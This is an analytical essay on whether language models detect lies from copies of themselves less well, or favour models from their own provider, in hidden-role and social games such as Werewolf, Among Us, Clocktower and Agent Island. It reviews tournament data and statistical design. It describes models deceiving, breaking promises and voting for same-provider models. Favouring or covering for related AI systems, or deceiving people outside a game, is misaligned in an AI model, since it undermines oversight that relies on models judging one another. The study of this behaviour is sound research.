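The 95% margins of error are between 13 and 18 points, so none of the estimates is distinguishable from zero. The pairing with Gemini is the most informative, because its win rates are all moderate. GPT-5-mini belongs to the same family as GPT-5, so that row could show only what identical weights add to any family effect. The Qwen estimate would rise from 5 points to 20 if it used a figure from elsewhere in the same draft, where Qwen3-32B's spies win 87% of Resistance games against their copies instead of 57%. The draft labels the results in the table as earlier ones, so the rules or prompts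 may have changed between the two sets of results.

### How many games it takes

Suppose that all four win rates are near 50% and that each cell has n games. The variance of each win rate is then 0.25/n. The formula for s combines four independent win rates and halves the result, so the variance of the estimate is (4 × 0.25/n)/4 = 0.25/n, and its standard error is 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors in size. Therefore

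n = (2.80 × 0.5/s)² = (1.4/s)²

Detecting an effect of 5 points requires (1.4/0.05)² = 784 games in each cell, or 3,136 across the four cells. Detecting an effect of 10 points requires 196 in each cell, or 784 in all. With 30 games per cell, as in the GPT-5 comparisons, a researcher could expect to detect only effects of about 26 points or more. The SocialGym tournament has three games per cell, so a full table of its results by pair would not have helped much.

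Adding models reduces the number of games needed in each cell but increases the total. A complete grid of ten models has 100 cells, and 88 games per cell are enough to detect an average effect of 5 points, for a total of 8,800 games. This is affordable with small models. He et al. spent about $170 in API fees on their tournament of 4,588 games, with the open models running on their own hardware.

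Researchers can learn somewhat more from each game. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, a follow-up to SocialGym, replays the same deals with the same seating for every version of a model, so a lucky deal helps all versions equally. This helps less if conversations soon diverge. In Survivor, one of the SocialGym games without hidden roles, a different player won in 73% of deals when He and colleagues simply played them again. Counting votes instead of wins also gives more data, since the 270 Werewolf games contained 2,082 daytime votes. But players in the same game influence each other, so these votes carry less information than 2,082 independent ones would.

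### What the subtraction leaves in

With only two models, a same-model effect can't be told apart from a quirk in how those two models play against each other. If A's lies happen to work unusually well on B, W(A, B) goes up and s comes out negative, even though neither model treats its copies differently from other models.

In the SocialGym follow-up, Qwen3-4B learned to deceive one particular opponent, a model with different weights from its own. It first imitated the moves of winning players and then learned by reinforcement from games against Gemma3-27B. During the second stage, its win rate as the deceivers rose from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met in training. As the detecting side, it improved by about 16 points against both. Partners matter even without such training. In simulations that mixed two models, *Disentangling Models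 from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found that an agent's own model explained 10% of the variation in comments per post, and its own model and its partner's together explained 28%.

With more models, an analyst can measure how much the results of cross-model pairs usually differ from the sum of the two models' skills, and check whether the results of same-model pairs differ more. Estimating a separate same-model effect, s, for each model also requires at least three models.

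#### Floors and ceilings

The formula assumes that a given difference in skill always changes the win rate by the same number of points. This fails near 0% and 100%, where the rate can't fall or rise much further. In Chameleon, for example, every model's deceivers won at least 90% of their same-model games, so a blind spot could hardly raise the rate.

Because win rates have less room to move near 0% or 100%, they can also show a same-model effect where none exists. Suppose that deceivers start with an advantage of 1 in log-odds, that A is better than B by 2 at lying and by 1 at detecting, and that facing a copy makes no difference. The deceivers' log-odds of winning are then 2 for A against A, 3 for A against B, 0 for B against A and 1 for B against B. With these values, the formula correctly gives (2 + 1 − 3 − 0)/2 = 0. With the corresponding win rates of 88%, 95%, 50% and 73%, it gives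 a same-model effect of 8 points.

Log-odds are therefore usually the better scale, but they make extreme cells very sensitive to single games. On this scale, the skill estimate for GPT-5-mini's werewolves against their copies is 18% instead of 34%, so the observed 37% looks more like a blind spot. However, the lower estimate depends on the one game in 27 that other models' werewolves won against GPT-5-mini's village. If they had won three, the estimate would be 42%. GPT-5's spies won all 30 of their games against Qwen3-32B, which makes the log-odds infinite. It is safer to choose rules and models that keep the win rate in every cell between roughly 20% and 80%, where the two scales mostly agree.

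#### Teammates, formatting and prompts

Werewolves who are copies of each other may coordinate better, because each can guess what the other will do. If one model fills each team, the werewolves have this advantage in all four cells, so it is counted as part of their lying skill and cancels out. At mixed tables it may not cancel out, because the werewolves may be copies of each other more often in the same-model games than in the others. Their better teamwork would then look like a failure of the villagers to detect them.

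Copies of a model can also do worse together because they think alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models playing with their own copies did significantly worse than people when the aim was to choose differently from their partner. Giving the copies different personas didn't close the gap. A similar problem arose in SocialGym after GPT-5-mini wrote itself a Werewolf playbook, which recommended calling test votes to see who would defend the target. When the werewolves had the playbook, both called such votes on the first day in 95% of games. The villagers cast 82% of their votes against the werewolves, whose win rate fell from 37% to 18%.

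Formatting errors, rather than deception, decide some games. SocialGym's engine requires every move in a fixed format and treats a reply it can't read as no action, so a badly formatted vote becomes an abstention. Outside one card-trading game that caused most of the failures, the engine could not use 0.05% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written, compared with 5.9% of Qwen3-1.7B's. A constant failure rate cancels in the formula because it makes a model a weaker liar and judge against everyone, but a rate that depends on the opponent does not cancel. The rate could depend on the opponent if, for instance, some pairings produce longer games. The other players can also see malformed moves and might learn to associate them with one team. Researchers should therefore report failures for each cell and check whether s persists when the affected games are excluded.

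Finally, He and colleagues gave all ten models the same prompt template, which may happen to bring out one model's skill at lying and another's at detecting lies. Prompts can matter a great deal. In games between copies of GPT-5-mini, the werewolves won between 18% and 67% of the time depending on which advice they received, while the villagers received none. If a prompt makes a model better or worse at lying to everyone, the formula removes the difference. But a prompt could also change how a villager treats familiar arguments, for example by telling it to imagine what it would say as a werewolf, and this would change s itself. Repeating the whole grid with several differently worded prompts would show whether an effect comes from the models or from one set of instructions.

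## What do the Werewolf, Avalon and Clocktower tournaments show?

Estimating a same-model effect requires win rates for each pair of models and for each model against its own copies. Few tournaments provide both, because their organizers mostly want to rank the models. A game between copies can't show which of two models is better, and a rating combines a model's results against all its opponents into one number.

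### Werewolf

Bailis and colleagues ran the oldest of these tournaments in 2024, with three models from Google and three from OpenAI. Each model first played ten games against each of the other two from its own provider, taking the werewolf side in half of them. The best model from each provider, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played a ten-game final, in which Gemini was stronger, especially as the village. Each model also played five games against itself, bringing the total to 100.

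A chart gives the villagers' win rate for each pair of models that played and for each model against itself, which are the figures the formula needs, but each rate comes from only five games. If the villagers win three of five, their true win rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and an estimate of the same-model effect for one pair would have a margin of error of plus or minus 44 points. All but ten of the games used models from a single provider, so we can learn little from them about how models from different companies read each other.

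In the final, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's 1.75 times. Bailis and colleagues think this gave Gemini's villagers more chances to catch GPT-4's werewolves. This habit of talking too much should make GPT-4 easier for any opponent to catch, so it would count as poor lying skill in the formula. It would be a same-model effect only if GPT-4's villagers, who also talk a lot, found it less suspicious than other models do.

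Foaster built a later benchmark on the same design and began with seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2. Each game has six players: two werewolves, a seer, two plain villagers and a witch, who can save one victim and poison one player. The players first elect a mayor who breaks ties, because the first day of Werewolf otherwise gives them little to argue about. Each pair of models played ten games, with the roles split evenly. GPT-5 finished well ahead of the others, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS came last.

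Foaster's tournament has no same-model games, because its seven models form 21 pairs and ten games per pair account for all 210 games. Foaster rates each model separately as werewolf and as villager, and in some games it records the players' voting intentions before and after each message.

Some of the games suggest that werewolves could be harder to catch when every player is the same model, even if no villager finds their lies more convincing. When Grok 4 played both werewolves against a village of Qwen3 models, the two defended each other so promptly that the villagers identified them as a pair. In a same-model game, the villagers would also reason alike, so two players agreeing would be weaker evidence that they were werewolves.

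Foaster describes villages exiling honest seers both when the seer and the werewolf were closely related models and when they weren't. In one game, Grok 4, as the seer, correctly accused a werewolf played by Grok 4 Fast. The werewolf called the accusation rushed and divisive, and the village exiled the seer. In another, Grok 4's werewolves got the village to exile a seer played by GPT-OSS by claiming to be the seer themselves. The first game could reflect a blind spot shared by related models, but single games can't establish whether a family connection makes such exiles more likely.

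Werewolf became public on Kaggle's Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the leaderboard. The leaderboard gives each model a single rating, which doesn't show how the model does against its own copies. The underlying games could be more useful because they put different models at the same table.

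### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more complex, and each player's role has its own power. The evil players know each other, and one of them, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon. Some of the information the game gives good players may be false, so they can mislead each other without lying.

Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked models on 386 games of Clocktower. Copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team, so no model had to identify evil players that were copies of itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, a gap that corresponds to winning 92% of games between the two.

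In one game, Astra played the evil team against a village of Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil, and accused a teammate, who had suggested this in private. The village executed the teammate, and a good player's power then confirmed that the teammate was evil. The village trusted the Demon for the rest of the game and lost. There is no comparison with an Astra village, which might have seen through the plan because the same model devised it, or might have found it just as convincing.

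Patel spent about $20,000 on Clocktower games, or roughly $50 per game. At that price, the 784 games needed to detect a same-model effect of 10 points with two models would cost about $40,000.

Clocktower Radio, another public benchmark of the same game, has more games but few per pair of models. Two models play each other in mirrored eight-player games. The leaderboard lists 25 entries and 1,322 games, an average of only about four for each of the 300 possible pairs. The evil team won 40% of the games. Kimi K2.6 is first, though its margin of error overlaps with those of several models below it. The leaderboard gives each model's win rates on the good and evil teams, but not its results against particular opponents.

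Five of the models appear twice on the leaderboard, with different reasoning settings. If GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning ever played GPT-5.2 with low reasoning, the liar and the judge presumably had the same weights. But sharing weights doesn't guarantee equal skill. GPT-5 mini won 59% of its games on the good team with medium reasoning and only 23% with low reasoning.

The win rates also show that same-model results could differ widely between models without any same-model effect. DeepSeek V3.2 won 37% of its games as evil, 3 points below the 40% average, while evil teams won 87% of games against it, 47 points above average. Adding both differences to the average predicts that DeepSeek's evil team would beat its own copies 84% of the time. The same calculation gives 30% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which is much better as the good team.

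### Avalon

The evidence from Avalon is the thinnest. Ellawela's study of how reputations develop over repeated games uses GPT-5.1 for every player, so it can't show whether another model would have trusted the evil players less.

There appear to be no published results by pair of models for any mixed-model Avalon tournament. The closest substitute is The Resistance, and an earlier draft of the SocialGym paper gives complete results on that game for three pairs. Chance could explain any same-model effect in all three.

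Another difficulty with repeated games between several models is that a villager could learn how a particular opponent lies, if players remember earlier games and each name always belongs to the same model. The villager might then be better at spotting lies from a different model it has often played than from a copy of itself it has rarely met. Giving players new names in every game would make this learning harder.

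### A game with nothing but talk

Carrot-Parsnip is a simplified hidden-role game played through a single conversation among five players. Four are Carrots and one is the Parsnip, and only the Parsnip knows everyone's role. After three rounds of discussion the players vote once, and anyone with at least three votes is eliminated. The Carrots win if they eliminate the Parsnip. The game has no seers or mission results, so the Carrots can identify the Parsnip only from what it says and how it says it.

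The game's designer ran 250 games with GPT-4o-mini in every seat. The Carrots caught the Parsnip in 63 of them, or 25.2%, compared with the 20% expected from eliminating a random player every game. Random elimination would do this well about 2.6% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger if we exclude the 21 games in which the players eliminated nobody. Of the 229 players they eliminated, 27.5% were the Parsnip, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time.

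GPT-4o-mini can therefore tell from conversation alone when a copy of itself is lying, though only slightly better than chance. The games don't show whether this is because it detects lies well or because it lies badly. The designer read transcripts from these experiments and thought Parsnips often gave themselves away by casting suspicion on others too early.

A round-robin between five inexpensive models came closer to the right design. Each pair played 20 games, ten with each model as the Parsnip and the other as the Carrots, and each model also played ten against itself, for 250 games in all. The published results give only totals for each model and role, and the headings of the two role columns seem to be swapped. As labeled, the columns show Grok 4.1 Fast doing exceptionally well as the Parsnip, but the accompanying discussion describes it as exceptional at catching the Parsnip. If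 the headings are swapped, Grok's Carrots won 78% of their games, while the other models' Carrots won between 22% and 32%.

Each total includes the ten same-model games but doesn't list them separately. Ten games alone would show little, because if the Carrots won six of them, their true win rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The five models together have 50 same-model and 200 cross-model games, enough to detect an average same-model effect of about 22 percentage points. The tournament cost about $6, so a hundred times as many games would cost about $600 and would be enough to detect an average effect of about 2 points.

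In most of Grok's games as the Carrots, the Parsnip was the only player that wasn't Grok, so the Groks might have succeeded simply by voting against the player that was a different model. To test this, the designer seated Claude Haiku 3 with four Groks for 100 games. Haiku was the Parsnip in half of them. In the other half everyone was a Carrot, and the players won if they eliminated nobody. The players knew only that the two versions were equally likely.

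The Groks eliminated Haiku in 23 of the 50 games where it was the Parsnip, but in only 5 of the 50 where it was honest. They were clearly responding to something about how Haiku played the Parsnip, not just to its usual style. However, they never eliminated another Grok in the games where Haiku was honest. If they had chosen randomly among the five players, there would have been about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all five mistaken eliminations falling on Haiku.

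This fits own-model favor, since the Groks trusted honest copies more than an honest stranger. But Haiku 3 is an older model and may sound suspicious to every model. Seating one Grok with four Haikus would help separate the two explanations. If the Haikus also eliminated the honest Grok more often than each other, Haiku's suspicious manner could not fully explain the results.

A few games with a stronger model suggest that a model has some insight into its own copies. Under slightly different rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the Parsnip won 19 of 20 games against Grok and a Mistral model, and drew the other. Against its own copies, it won only five of nine. A gap this large is unlikely to be luck, but Sonnet may be better than the other two models at catching any Parsnip. Testing whether its advantage is specific to its copies would require games in which Grok or the Mistral model plays the Parsnip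 against Sonnets.

### Among Us

The most useful games come from *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University that introduces AmongUs-X, a text version of the video game Among Us. Four or five crewmates move between 14 rooms doing tasks, while one or two impostors kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win by matching the crewmates in number or surviving until time runs out.

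Mirakhor ran 1,920 same-model games with 21 models from seven families, and 6,798 cross-model games with 20 of them. In each cross-model game, one model played all the crewmates and another played the impostors. Only 37 of the 190 possible pairs played each other, but each of those pairs also played with the roles swapped. Most of the cross-model games were between open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 120 games per pair in each role assignment.

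Before and after the discussion in each meeting, each player also privately reports the probability that each other player is an impostor. Mirakhor measures detection by how close the crewmates' probabilities are to the truth, and deception by how much the discussion lowers their suspicion of an impostor. If a crewmate's suspicion of an impostor rises from 30% to 50%, the impostor's deception score for that crewmate is −0.20.

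Across the 20 models, ratings based on wins as the crew correlated at 0.81 with detection scores. Ratings based on wins as the impostor correlated at only 0.22 with deception scores, and the 95% interval included zero, so winning as an impostor is poor evidence that anyone believed the impostor's lies. Impostor ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a score that combines killing and surviving.

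In the same-model games, every model's average deception score was negative, from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that crewmates usually became more suspicious of the impostor during the discussion. These scores are not enough to support Mirakhor's conclusion that the impostors won without ever successfully deceiving anyone. Crewmates also share what they saw, so suspicion of a guilty player would often rise even if the player kept quiet. An impostor whose lies kept suspicion from rising further would still get a negative score.

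The detection scores also don't always mean that the crewmates knew much. Each score is one minus the average squared error, so a crewmate can score well by giving every player the same probability. In games with two impostors, about a third of the players a crewmate had to judge were impostors. Giving everyone that probability would score about 0.77 or 0.78, depending on the number of crewmates, and the models averaged 0.75 and 0.78. In games with one impostor, the models beat this baseline, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 compared with about 0.82 and 0.84.

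#### Are copies easier to fool?

Mirakhor compares each model's scores in same-model and cross-model games. Detection scores changed only a little when a different model played the impostor. Deception scores were worse on average against other models than against copies, which Mirakhor takes as a sign that an unfamiliar crew is harder to fool. If true, this would be the most direct evidence so far that models either share a blind spot with their copies or favor them.

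But the comparison doesn't account for the crew's skill. The drop was largest for the models that deceived their own copies best, and those copies were often weak crewmates. Across the 21 models, detection and deception scores in same-model games correlated at −0.75. In these games, an impostor faces a crew with its own model's detection skill, so a model that is good at catching impostors will look like a bad liar because its copies catch it. Mirakhor instead describes the correlation as a trade-off between the two skills.

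Gemma-4-31B had one of the best detection scores and the worst deception score. The models' deception scores are closer together in cross-model games than in same-model games, ranging from roughly −0.12 to −0.04. Models that had done unusually well against weak copies of themselves did worse against more typical opponents, and models that had faced strong copies did better. Differences in skill would produce this pattern even if playing against a copy had no effect of its own.

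Win rates allow a fairer comparison. The impostors won these shares of games:

| Crewmates and impostors | Against their own copies | Against other models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| 5 and 1 | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| 4 and 2 | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| 5 and 2 | 34.8% | 34.7% |
| Average | 25.9% | 27.4% |

Each pair played in both directions, so each model counts equally as liar and judge in both columns. If each model also had the same weight in both columns, the difference between the averages would equal the same-model effect, s. The weights differ, however, because Qwen3-32B took part in nine of the 37 pairings and Gemma-4-26B in two. Weighting the same-model results to match lowers their average or leaves it about the same, at 25% or 26%, depending on whether each game or each pairing counts equally.

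The impostors did about 1 or 2 points worse against their own copies, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The games with one impostor may distort this estimate, because impostors win so few of them that differences in skill alone can look like a same-model effect. In the games with two impostors, without the weighting, they did 1.5 points better against their copies, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The average same-model effect in this version of Among Us therefore seems unlikely to be much larger than 5 points in either direction.

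The average could still hide opposite effects in different models. Mirakhor charts how the games in each matchup ended, which would allow separate estimates. With 120 games per matchup and win rates like these, an analyst could expect to detect an effect of about 11 percentage points in a single pair of open models. The charts also separate ejections from other endings, so the analyst could measure how often the crew ejects the last impostor. That would be a better measure than wins, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

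#### Same family, different family

Of the 74 matchups, counting each direction separately, 28 are between models of the same family and 46 between models of different families. Mirakhor found only slight differences in win rates between the two groups. The average squared error of the crewmates' beliefs was also nearly the same, at 0.190 within families and 0.192 across them. If models of the same family were much harder for crewmates to judge, the error within families should be clearly higher, unless those crews were more skilled or their opponents worse at lying.

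The family labels blur the comparison between games within a family and games between families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B counts as a DeepSeek model, although its name indicates that it started as a Llama model, so its games against Llama-3.1-8B count as games between families. Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking counts as two models of one family, as does GPT-5.4-Mini with and without reasoning, though the two versions in each pair presumably have the same weights. Games between these versions could show whether thinking longer helps a model catch its own copies, but there are at most 40 in each direction.

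Mirakhor also reports that the crewmates' stated probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated in cross-model games, against related and unrelated models alike. This result is hard to trust because, for most models, the calibration table lists only 2% of the players being judged as impostors. A crewmate judges at most six others, and at least one of them is an impostor until the game ends, so the figure should be at least 17%. In the same-model games, it is between 20% and 37%.

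#### Who writes the lies?

The software around the models may hide a same-model effect. After a kill, AmongUs-X gives the impostor an alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie: defend the alibi, frame someone else or claim to have witnessed something. It also rejects messages in which impostors incriminate themselves. This filter raised the share of impostor messages containing a false alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%. The model still chooses the lie and its wording, but the software often gives every model the same basic story.

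The software also helps the crewmates. It compares what players say with its record of where everyone was, and can add a "LIE DETECTED" label to a listener's prompt. This leaves models less to invent or notice, so there is less room for insight or a shared blind spot to make a difference. Mirakhor added these aids so that confused models wouldn't decide the games by accident, which is sensible for ranking. Werewolf without such aids could still show a larger effect.

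### How well models catch their copies

The tournaments rule out the strongest version of the shared blind spot, in which a model can't detect its copies' lies at all. GPT-4o-mini caught its copies more often than chance from conversation alone. For all 21 models in Among Us, discussion made the crewmates more suspicious of their lying copies, though the software's labels and other players' sightings helped.

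They also show no sign of a large average effect on who wins. The Among Us estimate is close to zero, and so is the average difference across ten models in the SocialGym version of The Resistance. Copies should have the best chance to fool or recognize each other in a game that depends on talk alone, and neither of these games does. Carrot-Parsnip does, but its published totals don't separate the same-model results.

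Almost all of these tournaments give each side a single model, so they also can't separate a blind spot from own-model favor. The Game Arena records might make this possible. If the organizers filled each of the eight seats at random from the eight models, about 22,600 of the 31,472 games (72%) should include a player on the village side who shares a model with exactly one of the two werewolves. After a correction for lying skill, the votes could show whether these players vote against that werewolf less often than they vote against the other.

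## Do models side with players from their own provider?

The Game Arena records could show whether villagers are more lenient toward a werewolf that shares their model. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) looked for a similar preference among models from the same provider. Language models played an elimination game based on the television show *Survivor*, and a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get a vote from a model from its own provider than from another provider's model.

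Seven players start each game. In each of five rounds, every player picks someone for a private conversation, all the players give speeches, and then they vote secretly to eliminate one player. The two finalists each make a last speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. There are no teams or secret roles, and only one player can win, though players make pacts to survive.

Murphy gave the players random four-letter names such as PXBB, so a player could learn another's provider only from what it wrote and did. The 999 games used 49 models. No model appeared twice in the same game, so a voter could be a different model from a finalist's provider, as when GPT-5.2 votes for GPT-5.4, but never a copy of the finalist.

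### The final vote

Murphy kept only the games whose finalists came from different providers, paired each voter with each finalist, and fitted this equation:

vote = α(finalist's provider) + β × (same provider) + error

The vote is 1 if the voter chose that finalist and 0 if it didn't. Each provider has its own α, the chance that one of its finalists gets a vote from another provider's model. α was 61% for OpenAI, 50% for Anthropic and 41% for both Google and xAI. β is the increase in that chance when the voter and finalist come from the same provider. Across 3,601 observations, β was 8.26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68 to 11.84 that allows for correlation between votes in the same game.

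A second regression estimated β separately for each provider:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from own provider | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | +3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Only OpenAI's estimate is clearly above zero, although Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI. The estimates for Google and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from Anthropic's. The 12-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to attribute to chance, because its margin of error is about 8 points if the two estimates are independent.

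The pooled figure of 8.3 points probably overstates how far voters lean toward their own provider, because the "other" voters in the comparison include models from the rival finalist's provider, which presumably lean the opposite way. If each finalist shares a provider with a fifth of the voters, a lean of 6.6 points relative to a neutral voter would produce the full 8.3-point gap. Starting from an even split, 6.6 points is 0.27 in log-odds, and 8.3 points is 0.33. Awuni and colleagues found a similar lean, 0.27 to 0.30, when models graded text from their own family.

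### Skill, alliances, style and taste

Differences in skill between finalists could account for some of the effect. The α terms remove only the average popularity of each provider's finalists, and OpenAI's models ranged from first place to near the bottom. GPT-5.5, which was far ahead of every other model, played only 152 games, while many others played over 250. If it joined when the pool already held many OpenAI models, its finals would have had an unusually popular finalist and more OpenAI voters than usual, and the regression would count some of that popularity as loyalty. Comparing voters within the same game would settle this, because they all choose between the same two finalists after the same speeches. Murphy has published the game logs needed for this comparison.

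Earlier alliances are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the sample game that Murphy prints, players XTFR and ZJLW agreed in the first round not to vote against each other, but XTFR voted ZJLW out in the fifth. ZJLW then helped decide whether XTFR should win. If models from one provider make more pacts with each other, or keep them longer, they would have good reasons to support each other at the end.

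*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) suggests that past interactions can strongly affect how much agents favor their own group. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between members of both groups. Each agent then divided ten points between one member of each group, and could keep some. The group names alone produced favoritism of about 2 points. Seeing the earlier rounds added between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models. When Chen wrote a false history in which an agent's group had favored the other group, the favoritism reversed on all 15 models.

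An analyst could extend Murphy's regression to control for each voter's pacts with the finalists and the finalists' past votes against that voter. But a smaller β would then be hard to interpret. The models may have made those pacts because they already favored each other. If so, controlling for the pacts would remove part of the effect the analyst wanted to isolate.

Familiar wording could also win votes without any alliance. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) looked for groups based on model family among 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families. In one game, the agents had to agree on which peers to remove, as in Werewolf's daily vote, but there was no guilty party. When no labels identified the agents, they did not split along family lines in any of 12 experiments, although messages from a model's own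 family were slightly more predictable to it. But the test looks for whole factions and could easily miss a lean of 8 points.

Similar wording can also count against a player. In Murphy's sample game, QSZX noticed that PXBB and XTFR had condemned "disclosure-policing" in nearly the same words, and accused them of secretly coordinating. PXBB and XTFR had in fact agreed on that criterion. One other player found the accusation compelling, and the remaining three voted QSZX out. Two models from one provider might write the same phrase without having agreed on it, and other players could mistake them for a bloc.

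Finally, voters may like a finalist's strategy. XTFR and PXBB both asked for votes by arguing that their decisions had been consistent and open to checking. A model trained to value consistency would find this argument persuasive from anyone, but models from its own provider may be the most likely to make it. If β stayed the same after all the final speeches were rewritten in one neutral style, shared taste would explain the votes better than familiar phrasing.

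The lean toward players from the same provider may be weaker in newer models. The strongest model in Murphy's games was GPT-5.5. In Chen's games, GPT-6 Astra divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after playing the ten rounds, and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed almost no favoritism. Astra did take sides when Chen gave it an invented history of polarized groups, so the history it sees can still influence it.

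### Support is not belief

Voters in Agent Island choose which finalist should win, so the vote doesn't measure whether they can detect lies. A voter may back a finalist who fooled it because the deception was good play, and neither finalist has a hidden role that would make one of them the right choice. The result is evidence that models favor finalists from their own provider, but it doesn't show whether related models share a blind spot.

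Favoring players from the same provider would still matter in Werewolf, but a villager that trusts the wrong player may lose the game. An eliminated player in Agent Island has already lost, so favoring another player doesn't carry that risk.

The logs record both private conversations and secret votes, so they contain some evidence of deception. If one player promises not to vote for another and then does, an analyst can check whether the victim had relied on the promise. Comparing victims from the promiser's own provider with other victims would test much more directly whether models are more likely to believe lies from their own provider's models. Some players meant the promises they later broke, so the analyst would also need the players' private reasoning to identify lies. The logs include that reasoning for some providers.

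### Do liars go easy on their copies?

The liar's behavior, like the listener's, may depend on which models are playing. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an article on the experiment's own website, reports that Gemini 3 Flash played very differently against copies of itself.

The game is So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players place colored chips on piles and capture a pile by matching the color of the chip below. A player without chips is eliminated unless another player gives them one. The last player left wins, so players need allies and eventually have to betray them.

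In January 2026, Gemini played 146 games against GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. It sometimes offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and later announced that the bank was closed. Another 16 games had Gemini in all four seats. There, the players talked about taking turns instead:

| Gemini's messages | 146 mixed games | 16 Gemini-only games |
|---|---|---|
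| Mentions of "alliance bank" | 23 | 0 |
| Mentions of "rotation" | 12 | 377 |
| "Gaslighting" phrases | 237 | About 0 |

The article does not report how many mixed games included a bank proposal from Gemini, and how much 16 games can show depends on that number. About half of the 146 mixed games were silent, judging by the win rates in *Deception Scales*, a page of results on the same site, which leaves about 73 with talk. If the 23 mentions came from 23 different games, the chance of seeing none in 16 games at the same rate would be only 0.2%. If they all came from just five games, the chance would be about a third. A table of four Geminis offers more opportunities for someone to propose a bank, which makes the absence of any proposal there more informative.

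Talk about rotation changed much more. It came up about 24 times per game among copies of the same model, compared with once in every six mixed games with talk. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to luck.

Two of the article's other comparisons add little evidence. It reports that each Gemini won about 25% of the mirror games, but four copies of the same model have to average 25% however they treat each other. The "gaslighting" total counts uses of "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating", and the first three can be honest.

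It is also unclear whether the bank helped Gemini much. In the longest games, which started with seven chips per player, Gemini won 90% when players could talk and 70% when they could not. Each figure seems to come from ten games, so the difference is probably two wins and may be due to chance.

According to the article, Gemini cooperates when it expects others to reciprocate and exploits them when it detects weakness. A simpler explanation is that four copies of Gemini have the same habits. If one proposes a rotation, the other three are likely to accept because they might have proposed it themselves. They don't have to recognize a copy or judge its strength. Kimi K2 or Qwen3 might have ignored the same proposal, and Gemini would then have needed another plan.

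The bank also nearly disappeared when Gemini wasn't playing only copies of itself. According to a later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the phrase came up 7 times in 607 games between one person and three models. The low count is unsurprising, since some of those games didn't include Gemini and people usually eliminated the models early. But it makes the bank's absence from all-Gemini games weak evidence that Gemini knew it was among copies. Seating one Gemini with three copies of a different, equally strong model would help show whether Gemini behaved differently because its opponents were strong or because they shared its weights.

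Gemini players that talked about taking turns weren't necessarily honest, either, since every mirror game still had one winner and three losers. A player that praised the rotation until it could win, and then abandoned it, deceived the others at least as well as one that opened a bank.

### Telling a model who it is playing

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Some prompts told the model that it faced "another AI agent", and others that it faced itself. In each round, a player gets 10 points and decides how many to put in a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players divide it equally. With two players, each point contributed gives each of them 0.8 points, so contributing raises the pair's total but lowers the contributor's own score.

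In the first study, each model was told that its opponent was the same model as itself, but GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3 235B. The effect of this statement depended on the rest of the prompt. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, telling them that the opponent was a copy reduced their average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both were instructed to maximize their own payoff, it raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points. Long and Teplica suspect that beliefs about the opponent's abilities play a part, since the models sometimes remarked that both players could reason equally well, though they seldom mentioned playing themselves.

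These effects were sensitive to the setup. For a second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing, and no longer asked for their reasoning. Among selfish players, the label's effect then ranged from a decrease of 0.6 points to an increase of 0.5.

The third study used four real copies of one model at a time. Their behavior differed between the two conditions in 7 of 12 comparisons, and only the label could have caused this, since copies played in both. Sonnet 4 with the collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it was told that it was playing with itself, the opposite of the first study's result. A label can change how a model treats its copies, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

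The players in these games exchanged no messages, so they could not lie to each other. There appears to be no published hidden-role experiment in which the model playing the werewolf is told whether the villagers are copies of itself.

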